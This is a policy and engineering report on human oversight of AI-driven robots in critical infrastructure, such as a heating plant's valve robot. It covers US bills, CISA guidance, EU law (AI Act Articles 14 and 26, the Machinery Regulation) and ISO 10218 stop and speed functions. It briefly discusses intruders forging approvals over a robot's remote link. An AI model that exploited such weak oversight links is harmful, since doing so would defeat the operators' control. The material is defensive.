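The Ohio bill exempts AI that implements "only those decisions previously made by a human decision maker". The heating company could claim this exemption because its valve robot waits for the supervisor's approval before each closure. But the robot finds the leak, picks the valve and proposes the closure, and the supervisor may have only the robot's report on which to base the decision. If approval alone were enough for the exemption, an operator could avoid the duty by adding an approval step.

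California State Senator Jerry McNerney has tried to require human oversight directly. His first bill would have applied to state agencies that use AI to run critical infrastructure. The Senate passed it 37–0 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 833*, 2025), but an Assembly committee held it back in August 2026.

McNerney's second bill (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1011*, 2026) covers electricity and gas companies. It would require the state's utilities commission to set standards by 2028, including human approval for any use of AI that is "high risk, safety sensitive, or would have a material operational impact". An earlier version also required the people giving approval to have relevant expertise, enough time and information to evaluate the AI's output, and authority to reject it without being penalized. Companies could not design the work so that rejection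 was impractical. These conditions were valuable because an inspector could check them, for example by looking at whether the supervisor's screen shows the pressure behind valve 12 or only the robot's request. An amendment of 18 May 2026 replaced them with a general duty to employ enough staff for "meaningful" review. Ten days later, the Senate moved the bill to its inactive file at McNerney's request.

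### Guidance on AI in operational technology

Operational technology is the computer equipment that monitors and controls machinery, such as the controllers that run pumps and burners. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from the United States and six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, a guide for operators that add AI to these systems. The guidance is voluntary, but it contains much of what Montana's legislature removed.

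The guidance distinguishes AI that only recommends actions from AI that directly controls equipment. Operators can feed recommendations into the procedure they already use to approve changes. They should be more careful with AI that directly controls equipment, because a problem can grow before anyone notices it. CISA advises operators to limit the use of such AI without a human in the loop. Where an AI changes the control logic, they should add points where a person steps in, for instance when a reading crosses a safety threshold or a second sensor gives a conflicting reading.

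The guidance also recommends comparing an AI's false alarms with the number of real events, which matters for a supervisor who approves requests. If the patrol robot checks 400 pipe joints a day and wrongly reports a leak at 1% of them, it raises four false alarms a day. With one real leak every 100 days, the supervisor sees about 400 false alarms for each real leak. Nearly all of the robot's valve requests would therefore be wrong, even though it is right about 99% of sound joints. The supervisor needs another source of evidence, and CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against other sensors or their own senses. In the heating plant, the supervisor could check a pressure gauge or send a fitter to look.

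For fail-safe design, CISA advises that an AI system should "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations" and that the plant should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should set performance limits below which the plant switches back, and write down how to bypass or replace the AI. If the valve robot loses power halfway through turning a handwheel, its gripper should release so that a fitter can finish the job, and someone on every shift must know how to do this. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI can lose these manual skills.

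The firmest statement is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants, because they can invent plausible but false information. Many of the vision-language-action models that control newer robots build on language models. The heating company could use such a model to guide the arm to the valve, but it should rely on a conventional pressure switch to determine whether closing the valve is safe.

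Most of the other advice is less definite. An operator cannot tell from "limit" or "use caution" whether a particular valve needs approval. Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, but it does not specify which valves need approval either.

### Matching oversight to the task

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, propose an answer. They assign each of the four oversight arrangements to a type of infrastructure task:

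- Human out of the loop: routine operation and physical stabilisation that is too fast for people, such as balancing a grid within milliseconds.
- Human on the loop: predictive maintenance and steady operation, where a person must be able to take over if the AI misreads a fault.
- Human in the loop: restoring or reconfiguring a service, and other decisions where a mistake could cause major harm.
- Human in command: crises and disaster recovery, where people set the goals, limits and priorities within which the AI works.

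Sharma and Pursiainen base the scheme on existing research and standards and do not test it in a working plant. They mainly argue that AI can handle the kinds of variation in its training data but can behave unpredictably in new situations, which are common in a crisis. They accept that people's judgment also gets worse under stress, so they recommend combining human judgment with AI.

The scheme mostly gives sensible results for the heating plant. It matches the company's existing arrangements for patrols and valve closures. If several pipes burst during a cold spell, the plant manager decides which streets lose heat first.

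It is harder to decide whether a robot should need approval to close a valve when a single pipe bursts. The closure can have serious consequences, which calls for approval, but it is also urgent, which favours automatic action. A pipe that loses 20 litres of scalding water a second releases 1,800 litres while the supervisor spends 90 seconds on the phone. Sharma and Pursiainen list response time and the consequences of error among their criteria but do not rank them. One solution is to decide in advance which valves the robot may close without approval. These could include a valve that isolates only the pump room, if a fixed sensor also detects the burst and a fitter can easily reopen the valve. The robot would still need approval to close the valve that supplies the town.

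Their sector-wide recommendations are too coarse for this. They make human approval the default for health and hospital logistics, which includes delivery robots. A robot carrying clean sheets should not have to wait for approval at every corridor, though a person might reasonably confirm who receives a controlled drug.

The scheme also depends on someone noticing when to change arrangements. Sharma and Pursiainen expect systems to switch between arrangements, but the EDPS warns that an AI may not recognise a situation it cannot handle. The heating company would do better to base the switch on simple external signs, such as two simultaneous pressure alarms or a lost radio link.

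Grid balancing clearly calls for automatic action, because frequency can fall too fast for a control-room operator to read an alarm, choose a response and carry it out. When a grid suddenly loses generation, its frequency starts to fall at a rate of f × p ÷ (2H), where f is the normal frequency, p is the share of generation lost, and H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning generators could supply the grid's full output. In a 50 Hz grid with an H of 4 seconds that loses a tenth of its generation, the rate is 50 × 0.1 ÷ 8, or about 0.6 Hz per second. Without a response, the frequency falls within 1.6 seconds to 49 Hz, the level at which grids in continental Europe start to disconnect customers automatically.

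A task that is too fast for a person does not necessarily need a learned model. Conventional generator controls and protective relays follow fixed rules and have handled such tasks for decades. An AI could suggest better settings for them, which engineers could approve days in advance. This arrangement fits both CISA's advice and Sharma and Pursiainen's condition that safeguards must make fully automatic operation safe. If the AI fails, the grid returns to its old settings, and no one has to balance it by hand.

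### Security of robots with remote links

Human approval protects the heating plant only if it comes from the supervisor. An intruder who gets into the radio network could send a false approval or block the supervisor's stop command. Researchers have found serious security flaws in commercial robots.

The operator's duties come from the EU's NIS2 Directive, a 2022 law on the cybersecurity of important services. It generally covers companies in listed sectors, such as district heating, that have at least 50 employees or more than €10 million in annual turnover. It also covers critical entities under the CER Directive, whatever their size. These companies must manage the risks to their networks, which includes controlling access, keeping backups, handling incidents and checking their suppliers' security. They must also report serious incidents to the authorities. Senior managers must approve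 and oversee these measures, so the heating company's board cannot leave cybersecurity entirely to the robot's maker.

The company should find out who can log in to the robot. The maker's technicians may connect from another country to install updates, and the robot stores a map of the plant and hours of video. The company could block the maker's access except during agreed maintenance periods, require a second proof of identity besides a password, and make sure the robot can work without the maker's servers. CISA advises operators to ask suppliers whether their products can run without a constant internet connection.

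The robot's maker has separate duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most products that connect to a device or network and applies in full from 11 December 2027. The Act exempts type-approved road vehicles and certified aircraft, which have separate security rules. A maker must sell its robot without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. It must also fix new vulnerabilities for as long as customers can be expected to use the product, normally at least five years. Robots put on the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them after that date. As a result, many plants will have robots without this protection for years.

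The Machinery Regulation deals with security only where it affects safety. Its clause on "protection against corruption" requires that connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The maker must identify the software and data that are critical for safety and protect them against accidental or deliberate changes. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in that software. The clause would apply if an intruder raised the 150 kg robot's speed limit from 1.5 to 3 metres per second, which would increase its kinetic energy at full speed fourfold, to 675 joules. It would not apply if an intruder only watched the video, but the Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2 address that risk.

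These laws leave most of the engineering detail to standards. The main series for industrial control systems is IEC 62443, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It calls for the operator to divide a plant into zones, each grouping equipment with similar security needs, and to control every connection between zones, called a conduit. Each zone gets a target security level from 1, protection against accidental misuse, to 4, protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources and strong motivation. The series is voluntary, but an operator can make compliance a condition of purchase.

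A robot with an arm complicates this division. Valve 12 has a handwheel and no network connection, so until now an intruder had to enter the building to close it. Now someone who hacks into the robot's zone can close the valve from another country. The robot's zone therefore needs at least as much protection as the company would give every valve the arm can reach if those valves were motorised.

Remote supervision also conflicts with one of CISA's main security recommendations, which is to send data out of the plant's control network without leaving a permanent way in. A robot that only reports leaks can follow this recommendation, but a supervisor who must stop the robot or approve a valve closure needs an inbound link, which an intruder can also try to use. The heating company can reduce the risk by keeping the link inside the plant and accepting only a few commands, such as "stop", "approve"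 and "return to base". The stop button should work without a password, because the company loses only one patrol if someone presses it wrongly. A false approval could cut off the town's heat, so the robot should accept approvals only from a supervisor who has logged in, and only for the valve named in its request.

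## Human oversight duties in European product law

A company can only supervise a robot whose maker has built it for supervision. The heating plant's supervisor cannot refuse a valve closure if the screen has no option to refuse it, and cannot judge a leak report containing only the word "leak". European product law therefore places most oversight duties on the maker, before the sale. Article 14 of the AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk AI, and the Machinery Regulation sets more specific ones for autonomous mobile machines. Since July 2026, Article 14 has not applied directly to most AI in machinery, although it may still apply directly to the AI that decides when to close a valve.

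### Five abilities in Article 14

The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires makers to design high-risk AI so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Oversight has to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The maker can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the user to take, or do both. Paragraph 4 lists five things that the supervisor must be able to do. For the valve robot, they might mean the following:

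- Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies: the manual gives the leak detector's error rates and the conditions in which the maker tested it. The screen flags a fogged camera, or a patrol that takes 55 minutes when 40 is normal.
- Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output: the screen shows the plant's own pressure reading beside the robot's request, and "approve" is not the default.
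- Interpret the output correctly: the screen explains what a figure such as "confidence 80%" means.
- Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output: the supervisor can refuse a closure, and the arm can reopen any valve it can close.
- Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state: the robot does not come to rest across an emergency exit, or with its gripper locked on a half-closed valve.

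The robot's output is easy to misinterpret. When real leaks are rare, nearly all of its alarms are false, even if the model reports 80% confidence each time. The score may only reflect how closely a picture resembles the leaks in the training data, but a supervisor will naturally read it as a four-in-five chance of a leak. A maker could help by showing how many earlier alarms with the same score were real.

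The requirement on automation bias is weak, because the supervisor only has to be able to "remain aware" of it. A warning in the manual would arguably be enough. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers, its term for makers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also find the awareness requirement difficult to enforce. In the heating plant, the context might be a night shift with six other alarms on the screen, which the robot's maker cannot control. Article 14 also names only the error of relying too much on the system, although a supervisor who has seen 400 false alarms may well make the opposite error and dismiss a real one.

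A supervisor cannot undo a scald caused by a robot the way a bank can withdraw a wrong credit decision. Where the harm is irreversible, the supervisor needs a say before the robot acts, but Article 14 does not generally require this. It requires prior human confirmation only for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately verify a match, with exceptions for law enforcement and border control. For all other systems, the supervisor's abilities need only be "appropriate and proportionate", so the maker of a robot that operates valves could argue that a stop button is enough.

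### The user's duty to appoint competent people

The maker of an AI system can provide a "refuse" button, but the deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses the system, chooses who operates it. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers of high-risk AI must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

In the heating plant, a competent supervisor knows which streets lose heat when valve 12 closes, and one with authority can refuse the closure without phoning the plant manager. "Support" is vaguer, but it could include enough time to check a request. The earlier version of California's SB 1011 explicitly required that time, along with protection from penalties for refusing. Article 26 mentions neither and leaves users free to organise their own staff.

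Users must also follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using high-risk AI at work. Users must suspend use and inform the maker or distributor and the authorities if they have reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed.

The Act's duty to suspend implicitly requires a heating company that depends on its robot to have a way to run the plant without it. Otherwise, suspending the robot would endanger the heat supply. This implicit requirement is close to the fallback duty that Montana's legislature removed from its bill.

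The July 2026 amendments weakened a related rule on AI literacy, which covers users of AI in general. Companies previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient knowledge of AI. They now have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but need not guarantee any particular level. Article 26 still sets a stricter requirement of competence for high-risk systems.

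### Supervision of autonomous mobile machines

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), is more concrete than Article 14. It defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with a mode in which it ensures all its essential safety functions within its working area without permanent interaction by an operator. This definition covers warehouse robots and the patrol robot, and would cover a humanoid that walks around a factory by itself, but it excludes a fixed arm.

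Section 3.2.4 of the Regulation's Annex III requires such machines to have, "where relevant", a supervisory function. This is a remote link through which a supervisor receives information and alerts and can give limited orders. The supervisor does not have to watch continuously. Manufacturers must also avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration" under another part of the annex, so a design that depends on someone watching a video feed all night is hard to defend.

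The robot must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of its operation, movement and safe positioning. It must also alert the supervisor when an unforeseen or dangerous situation calls for intervention. A learned model may not recognise an unforeseen situation, so the maker should add alerts that do not depend on the model, such as those from a tilt sensor or from a timer that goes off when the robot is late at a checkpoint. Under the Regulation, if the state of the art makes an objective unreachable, the maker must get as close to it as possible.

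The supervisor may use the supervisory function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The valve robot also needs an "approve" command, which is not on this list. Its maker could reasonably argue that approval is a remote start of the arm. That reading would usefully require the robot to show the supervisor the valve before accepting an approval, because the listed commands may work only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational. If approval is not a start, the maker has to provide a separate remote control with its own safeguards.

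Read literally, the same sight condition would disable the supervisor's remote stop when steam fogs the camera, which is when the supervisor most needs it. That reading conflicts with other provisions, under which nothing may impede stopping and the emergency stop must be available at all times, in every operating mode. A sensible maker will limit the condition to commands that set the robot moving, and a harmonised standard may confirm that interpretation.

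Under the section's last rule, a machine must not be able to operate when its supervisory function is inactive. If the radio link fails, the patrol robot has to stop. This adds to the risk of mass stoppages in fleets that share a server. A maker with many customers in essential services should therefore have a second server or let each plant supervise its robots locally.

Under section 3.3 of the Regulation, an autonomous mobile machine must perform its safety functions by itself even when a supervisor gives it an order. Suppose a robot mistakes steam for a person and will not leave a pump room. Article 14 would let the supervisor override the AI's output, but section 3.3 would keep the robot where it is. The words "appropriate and proportionate" in Article 14 allow a maker to reconcile the two by leaving obstacle detection outside the override. This is usually right, because a supervisor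 looking through a fogged camera cannot reliably tell whether the doorway is clear. A fitter would still need to be able to go in and move the robot.

### Machines that keep learning

Section 1.2.1 of the annex limits how far a machine may change after the sale. The maker must set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. For control systems with "self-evolving behaviour", the risk assessment must also cover hazards that the maker can foresee from the intended evolution. Such a machine must stay within its defined task and movement space and record its safety decisions. It must also be correctable "at all times" so that it remains inherently safe.

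Suppose the patrol robot learns shorter routes and cuts the corner at pump 4 more closely each week, until it passes 20 centimetres from where fitters kneel to work. A fixed clearance of one metre, which the learning program cannot alter, would satisfy the first rule. Switching the robot off would make it safe for the moment but would not correct it, so to satisfy the duty of correction, someone must be able to restore last month's route or an earlier version of the software.

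The Regulation does not specify who makes the correction. If only the maker's technicians can do it, and the heating company blocks their remote access except during maintenance, the robot is not correctable at all times. The simplest solution is a local control that restores the last approved version without connecting to the maker.

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a model that keeps learning in the plant, but it may not cover one that the maker trains and then freezes before sale. The passage on intended evolution suggests that lawmakers had continued learning in mind. But the list of machines that need an outside assessment refers to self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches", and a frozen model is also a product of machine learning. Until the Commission or a court settles this, makers cannot be sure whether the duty of correction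 covers frozen models. They would be wise to provide for correction anyway, since a frozen model can be wrong from the start.

### How machinery left the AI Act's direct rules

Annex I to the AI Act lists product laws under which AI can become high-risk. For products in Section A, such as toys and lifts, makers must meet the Act's requirements, including Article 14. For products in Section B, such as aircraft and cars, similar requirements are supposed to come through the product's own law. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B. Articles 14 and 26 therefore do not apply directly to AI that is high-risk only because it is a safety component of a machine or is itself a product under the Machinery Regulation.

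To fill the gap, the Commission must adopt delegated acts, which are rules it issues under a power that an existing law gives it. These will add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. They must reflect:

- Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, which cover risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
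- Article 17, on quality management
- Article 19, on the logs that makers keep
- Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring after the sale and reporting serious incidents

The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. This requirement is stricter than the one for civil aviation, where the Commission only has to take the AI Act's requirements "into account". The European Parliament and the Council have two months to object, and either can extend that period by two months, so the Commission should adopt the acts by the end of March 2028. It does not appear to have published a draft as of early December 2026.

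The list omits Article 26. The Machinery Regulation's annex covers the design and construction of machines, so it is poorly suited to rules about a user's staff. The Commission therefore has to carry over the maker's duty to make override possible, but not the user's duty to appoint someone with the authority to override. The list also omits the Article 25 right to technical help from the original maker, which a new owner gains after turning an AI system into a high-risk one.

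Under machinery law, anyone who makes a "substantial" modification to a robot generally takes over the manufacturer's duties for the part affected. A modification is substantial if the manufacturer did not foresee it and it creates a hazard or increases a risk that calls for new protective devices tied into the safety controls, or for extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. A 30 kg arm raises the patrol robot's centre of gravity and can crush a hand, so the heating company could easily take on these duties by adding one. It could avoid this by buying an arm that the robot's manufacturer planned for and included in the original risk assessment.

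### Which AI in a machine counts

The delegated acts will cover only AI that is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on Annex I, which predate the July amendment, the AI must be a safety component of a product covered by that annex, or such a product itself, and the law on that product must require a third-party conformity assessment. The law firm Jones Day, in its briefing *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), expects market surveillance authorities to use the guidelines as a benchmark.

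AI can be a safety component because of its purpose or because of the consequences of its failure, as in the test for critical infrastructure. The Commission's example of a safety purpose is a vision system that detects people in a robot cell and makes the robot stop or slow down. One of its examples of dangerous failure is AI that directs the spraying of farmland, which may be intended to reduce chemical use but could endanger someone nearby if it makes an error.

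The July regulation wrote much of this approach into law through the exclusion for optimisation and similar purposes and the override for dangerous failures. It also excludes products that need an outside assessment only because of risks that do not affect health and safety, such as radio interference. So the patrol robot's AI does not become high-risk merely because the robot's radio needs an outside check on its use of the spectrum.

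Under the draft, failure includes late output and gradual drift as well as wrong answers, but the danger must be more than a theoretical possibility.

The Machinery Regulation defines safety components as only parts sold separately. The patrol robot's built-in braking software is therefore not a safety component under that regulation, but it is one under the AI Act. According to the draft, only the AI Act's definition counts for this classification.

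The Commission reads the second condition more broadly than its wording suggests, counting products even if their makers may assess them without an outside body by following harmonised standards. The Machinery Regulation's list of such products includes devices that detect people, so a detection camera that runs a frozen model would qualify. A robot with the same model built into its own software may not, because the list includes machines with built-in learned safety functions only if those functions are self-evolving. Two robots with identical detection could therefore face different AI requirements because one maker bought the camera as a finished device and the other built the model into the robot.

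### Which duties apply when

The 2006 Machinery Directive covers new robots until 19 January 2027 and has no rules on a supervisory function for autonomous machines. The oversight duties then take effect in three steps.

| Period | Machinery law | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January to 1 December 2027 | The maker must provide the supervisory function, independent safety functions and limits on learning | No high-risk duties yet |
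| 2 December 2027 to 1 August 2028 | Same duties | Article 14 binds the maker and Article 26 the user, if the AI has a use listed in Annex III |
| From 2 August 2028 | Same duties, plus the AI requirements in the delegated acts | Same duties for Annex III uses, though some AI in machinery may be exempt |

The Commission could make the delegated acts apply earlier, since August 2028 is only the latest date.

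Machinery law and the AI Act treat older designs differently. Under machinery law, every robot that a maker puts on the market from 20 January 2027 must comply, even if it is an older model. Under the AI Act, a maker that has lawfully sold one unit before the high-risk rules apply can keep selling the same type without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A maker of valve robots therefore has a reason to sell its first unit before 2 December 2027 and then avoid significant design changes, which could discourage safety improvements. For AI intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

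### Robots that still fall under Annex III

The AI Act's direct rules still apply to some robots after the move to Section B. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing before lawmakers adopted the amendment, note that AI in machines and robots can also be high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as critical infrastructure. The amended Article 2(2) limits the Act only for systems "classified as high-risk AI systems in accordance with Article 6(1)", meaning those that qualify through the product laws in Annex I.

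The valve robot probably falls under Annex III alone. The AI that decides to close valve 12 protects people and equipment from a burst pipe, which is not a hazard of the robot, so it is unlikely to be a machine safety function that triggers an outside assessment. If the heating company is a designated critical entity, Article 14 will apply to the valve decision from 2 December 2027, and the company will have to appoint a competent supervisor under Article 26. The robot may use a separate system to detect people, which only machinery law covers. In that case, the law would guarantee the supervisor's authority over the valve but not over the robot's braking.

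The outcome is less clear if one AI system qualifies under both annexes. This could become common, because a single vision-language-action model can control a whole robot. For example, such a model might keep learning in service, brake for people and also decide when to close valves. The word "only" in Article 2(2) suggests that the AI Act's requirements no longer apply once a system qualifies under Article 6(1). A recital supports this reading by stating that the Act's application to machines "should be limited" to the few provisions that Article 2(2) names.

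The Annex III duties probably survive. The July regulation has a special rule for Section A products that also have an Annex III use, so lawmakers knew that the categories could overlap, and they changed only the assessment procedure for those products. The opposite reading would also produce odd results. Article 26 would cover a robot with a separate, simpler valve program but not one that uses a single model for everything. The maker of the single-model robot would have to meet Article 14 for eight months, until Article 6(1) starts to apply on 2 August 2028 and the duty lapses. A court could still decide otherwise, and the delegated acts cannot settle the matter because they can amend only the Machinery Regulation.

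### Double regulation and workers' safety

Manufacturers supported the move because they objected to meeting two sets of rules for one machine. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement from a technology industry association, welcomed the political agreement of May 2026 as the end of "double conformity assessment". It estimated that a typical small or medium-sized company would save up to €600,000 in the first year. EUROGIP likewise expects that manufacturers will in principle no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine.

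That figure is an upper limit from an interested party, and "double assessment" overstates the problem. For Section A products, the AI Act makes its requirements part of the product's existing assessment, and makers can add AI risks to their current risk and quality management. A robot maker would mainly have faced a longer assessment. The complaint about overlapping documents, standards and definitions is stronger, but the move only partly fixes the overlap, because makers must still use the AI Act's definition of a safety component to tell whether the new machinery requirements apply to them.

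industriAll Europe, a federation of manufacturing unions, warned that excluding machinery and personal protective equipment from Section A would create "dangerous loopholes" where workers' lives are at stake. It asked for evidence that the existing rules were a disproportionate burden. It also objected that rewriting 12 separate product laws to include AI would hardly simplify anything. In the end, lawmakers moved machinery and left protective equipment in Section A. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* argues that AI increasingly does what mechanical safeguards or human judgement used to do, so its failure can injure or kill.

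Unions had more success with the Machinery Regulation's own AI provisions, which industry groups had wanted to postpone. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery safety company, the unions replied that companies that had not prepared since the announcement would not do so with more time. The industry groups dropped their request in March 2026 without giving a reason.

The delegated acts will determine how much protection workers lose in the design of the machines. If the Commission carries over Article 14 in full and on time, a new industrial robot will have to meet much the same oversight requirements as before the move, and from the same date as products still in Section A. An official assessment published by the Northern Ireland Assembly describes the change as "largely a technical product-regulation alignment measure". That is a fair description of the effect on makers, but it leaves out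 the effect on users. An employer whose robots have no Annex III use will have no duty under the AI Act to give the robots' supervisor authority, to inform workers' representatives or to suspend a robot that appears dangerous.

General workplace safety law covers part of this gap, since it requires employers to train people who use work equipment and to consult workers about new technology. It has no specific rule on a supervisor's authority to overrule a machine. National governments could add one, because the Machinery Regulation lets them make rules to protect people who use machinery, provided the rules do not lead to modifications of the machinery that conflict with the Regulation.

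## Stops, speed limits and force limits in industrial robot standards

A robot arm moving at 1 metre per second covers half a metre in half a second, which is too little time for a supervisor to see a colleague lean into the arm's path, decide what to do and press a button. Industrial standards therefore rely on safety functions, such as automatic stops and monitored speed limits, that work whether or not anyone is watching. The main standard is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in February 2025 for the first time since 2011.

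### Makers, integrators and scope

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* covers the robot by itself, as partly completed machinery, and sets requirements for the manufacturer. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the "robot application", which is the robot plus its gripper, the objects it handles, its program and the equipment around it. It sets requirements for the integrator, the company that assembles the application.

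The company that uses a robot is often also its integrator. Nelson Shea (2025) notes in *Warning! Explicit Content* that many companies buy equipment and assemble it themselves, and may wrongly think that Part 2 does not apply to them. Nelson Shea chaired the ISO working group on industrial robots and works for the robot maker Universal Robots. The heating company added the arm itself, so it is the integrator. To claim compliance, it has to assess the risks of the arm at the valve, choose the safeguards and write an instruction handbook for its staff.

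The revision absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification on robots that work beside people. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) explains that the specification had filled a gap in the 2011 edition. Neither part of the new edition uses the term "collaborative robot", because only a whole application can be safe for shared work. For example, an arm may need no fence when it hands foam blocks to a worker, but it needs one when it holds a knife.

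ISO 10218 applies only to workplaces that exclude the public. It does not cover the hazards of mobility when an arm sits on a mobile platform, or those of potentially explosive environments. The standard therefore covers the arm of the heating plant's second robot but not its driving. If gas could collect in the boiler hall, the company also has to follow separate rules on explosion protection, since a motor can ignite a leak. Similarly, the standard applies to the arms of a humanoid in a factory but not to its walking.

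According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, both parts became harmonised standards under the 2006 Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026. That status will soon be of little use for new robots, because the Machinery Regulation replaces the directive in January 2027 and requires a new reference.

### Robot classes and safety functions

The 2011 edition required much the same reliability from nearly every safety-related control, whatever the robot's size. Part 1 now divides robots into two classes. Class I is for very weak robots that are reasonably assessed as posing no significant hazard, and their controls can meet a lower standard of reliability. To put a robot in this class, the maker has to measure its arm's maximum force using a test in the standard. All other industrial robots, the vast majority, are in Class II.

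The new edition also spells out the safety functions. Nelson Shea counts "just a few" required functions in the 2011 version of Part 1 and more than 20 in the 2025 version. Besides stops, they include some that are less familiar:

- Monitored standstill: the motors keep their power while the robot stands still, and the safety system stops the robot if it moves.
- Stopping time and distance limiting: the controller keeps the robot slow enough to stop within a set time or distance.
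- Software-based limiting: the arm cannot leave a region that the integrator has defined.
- Start and restart interlock: the robot does not start again merely because power has returned or a gate has closed.

An explicit list makes robots easier to compare. Under the old edition, a buyer had to ask each maker which functions a robot had and how reliable they were. Nelson Shea says every manufacturer still has gaps to close and expects ISO's 2011 edition to be withdrawn in spring 2027.

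### Performance levels

Functional safety is the engineering discipline that shows a safety function will work when needed. Its usual measure is the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview from the industrial controls maker KEBA, links this measure to the performance levels of ISO 13849-1. The measure counts failures that leave the safety function unable to protect anyone, such as a relay that has welded shut and can't cut the power, but not failures that merely stop the robot.

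| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | At the upper limit, one in | Typical use in ISO 10218 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 years | |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years | Class I robots |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years | Emergency stop |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years | Protective stop, enabling function, reduced speed |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years | |

The years in the table are for one robot running day and night, and they are much less reassuring for a fleet. If 500 robots run continuously and their protective stops have the highest failure rate allowed at level d, about four of those stops will fail dangerously each year. Most of these failures injure nobody, because an injury also requires someone to be in the robot's way before a self-test or a technician finds the fault.

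The levels in the last column are defaults. IBF Solutions explains that a designer may choose a different level after a more comprehensive risk assessment, with more paperwork. The defaults allow the emergency stop, which a person has to press, to fail up to three times as often as the protective stop, which works automatically. This makes sense if the button is a backup for the automatic functions. It also means that a company should not remove a scanner on the grounds that the supervisor has a stop button.

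A low failure rate does not show that the designer chose the right function. A scanner mounted at knee height will miss a fitter lying on the floor, even if the scanner never fails. These rates also do not measure how often a learned model will misread an image when its hardware is working.

### Operating modes and the enabling device

The American National Standards Institute's article *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists three operating modes: automatic, manual at reduced speed and manual at high speed. The mode selector should lock in each position, for instance with a removable key, though access codes can be used instead. In automatic mode, the robot runs its program while fences, scanners or force limits protect people. In the manual modes, a person controls the robot, often from inside the cell, to teach it a movement or find a fault.

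Inside the cell, that person holds an enabling device, usually a three-position switch on a hand-held control unit. The robot can move only while the switch is in the middle position. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the robot. The third position is necessary because some people clench their hands when frightened, which would keep the robot moving if the switch were an ordinary hold-to-run button.

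An enabling device is a strict form of human in the loop, since the person has to keep giving permission for as long as the robot moves. Stopping the robot takes only a reflex, so the person doesn't have to diagnose the fault or pick the right command, and someone who faints will stop it by dropping the switch. Part 1 also requires a single point of control, so that a colleague outside can't start the robot while someone inside is holding the control unit.

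Reduced speed means no more than 250 millimetres per second. Suppose the person needs half a second to let go, the robot needs another 0.1 seconds to react, and its brakes can stop it from 1 metre per second in 0.3 seconds. An arm moving at reduced speed would travel about 16 centimetres before stopping, while one moving at 1 metre per second would travel 75 centimetres, enough to pin someone against a fence.

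### Emergency, protective and normal stops

A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a red button, and it ends all hazardous machine functions. A safeguard triggers a protective stop, for example when someone opens a gate or enters a scanner's field. The protective stop ends only the hazardous functions that the safeguard covers, so a conveyor in another part of the cell may keep running.

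The 2025 edition adds a normal stop, for uses such as the end of a shift. It must also be safe, for instance by not dropping the load. IBF Solutions says one purpose is to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. This is sensible, because workers who press the emergency stop every evening may no longer treat it as a sign of danger.

A separate standard on the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, sorts stops by what happens to the motor power. Universal Robots' *Glossary* describes the three categories:

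- Category 0: the controller cuts the power at once. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its planned path.
- Category 1: the motors bring the arm to rest along its path, and the controller then cuts the power.
- Category 2: the motors bring the arm to rest and keep their power.

An emergency stop must end with the power off, so it has to be category 0 or 1. Universal Robots uses category 1 for emergency stops, category 2 for protective stops, and category 0 for faults or breached safety limits. Cutting the power immediately, as category 0 does, is not always safest, because the arm can leave its path and hit someone. Category 0 suits faults because the controller may no longer be able to bring the arm to a controlled stop.

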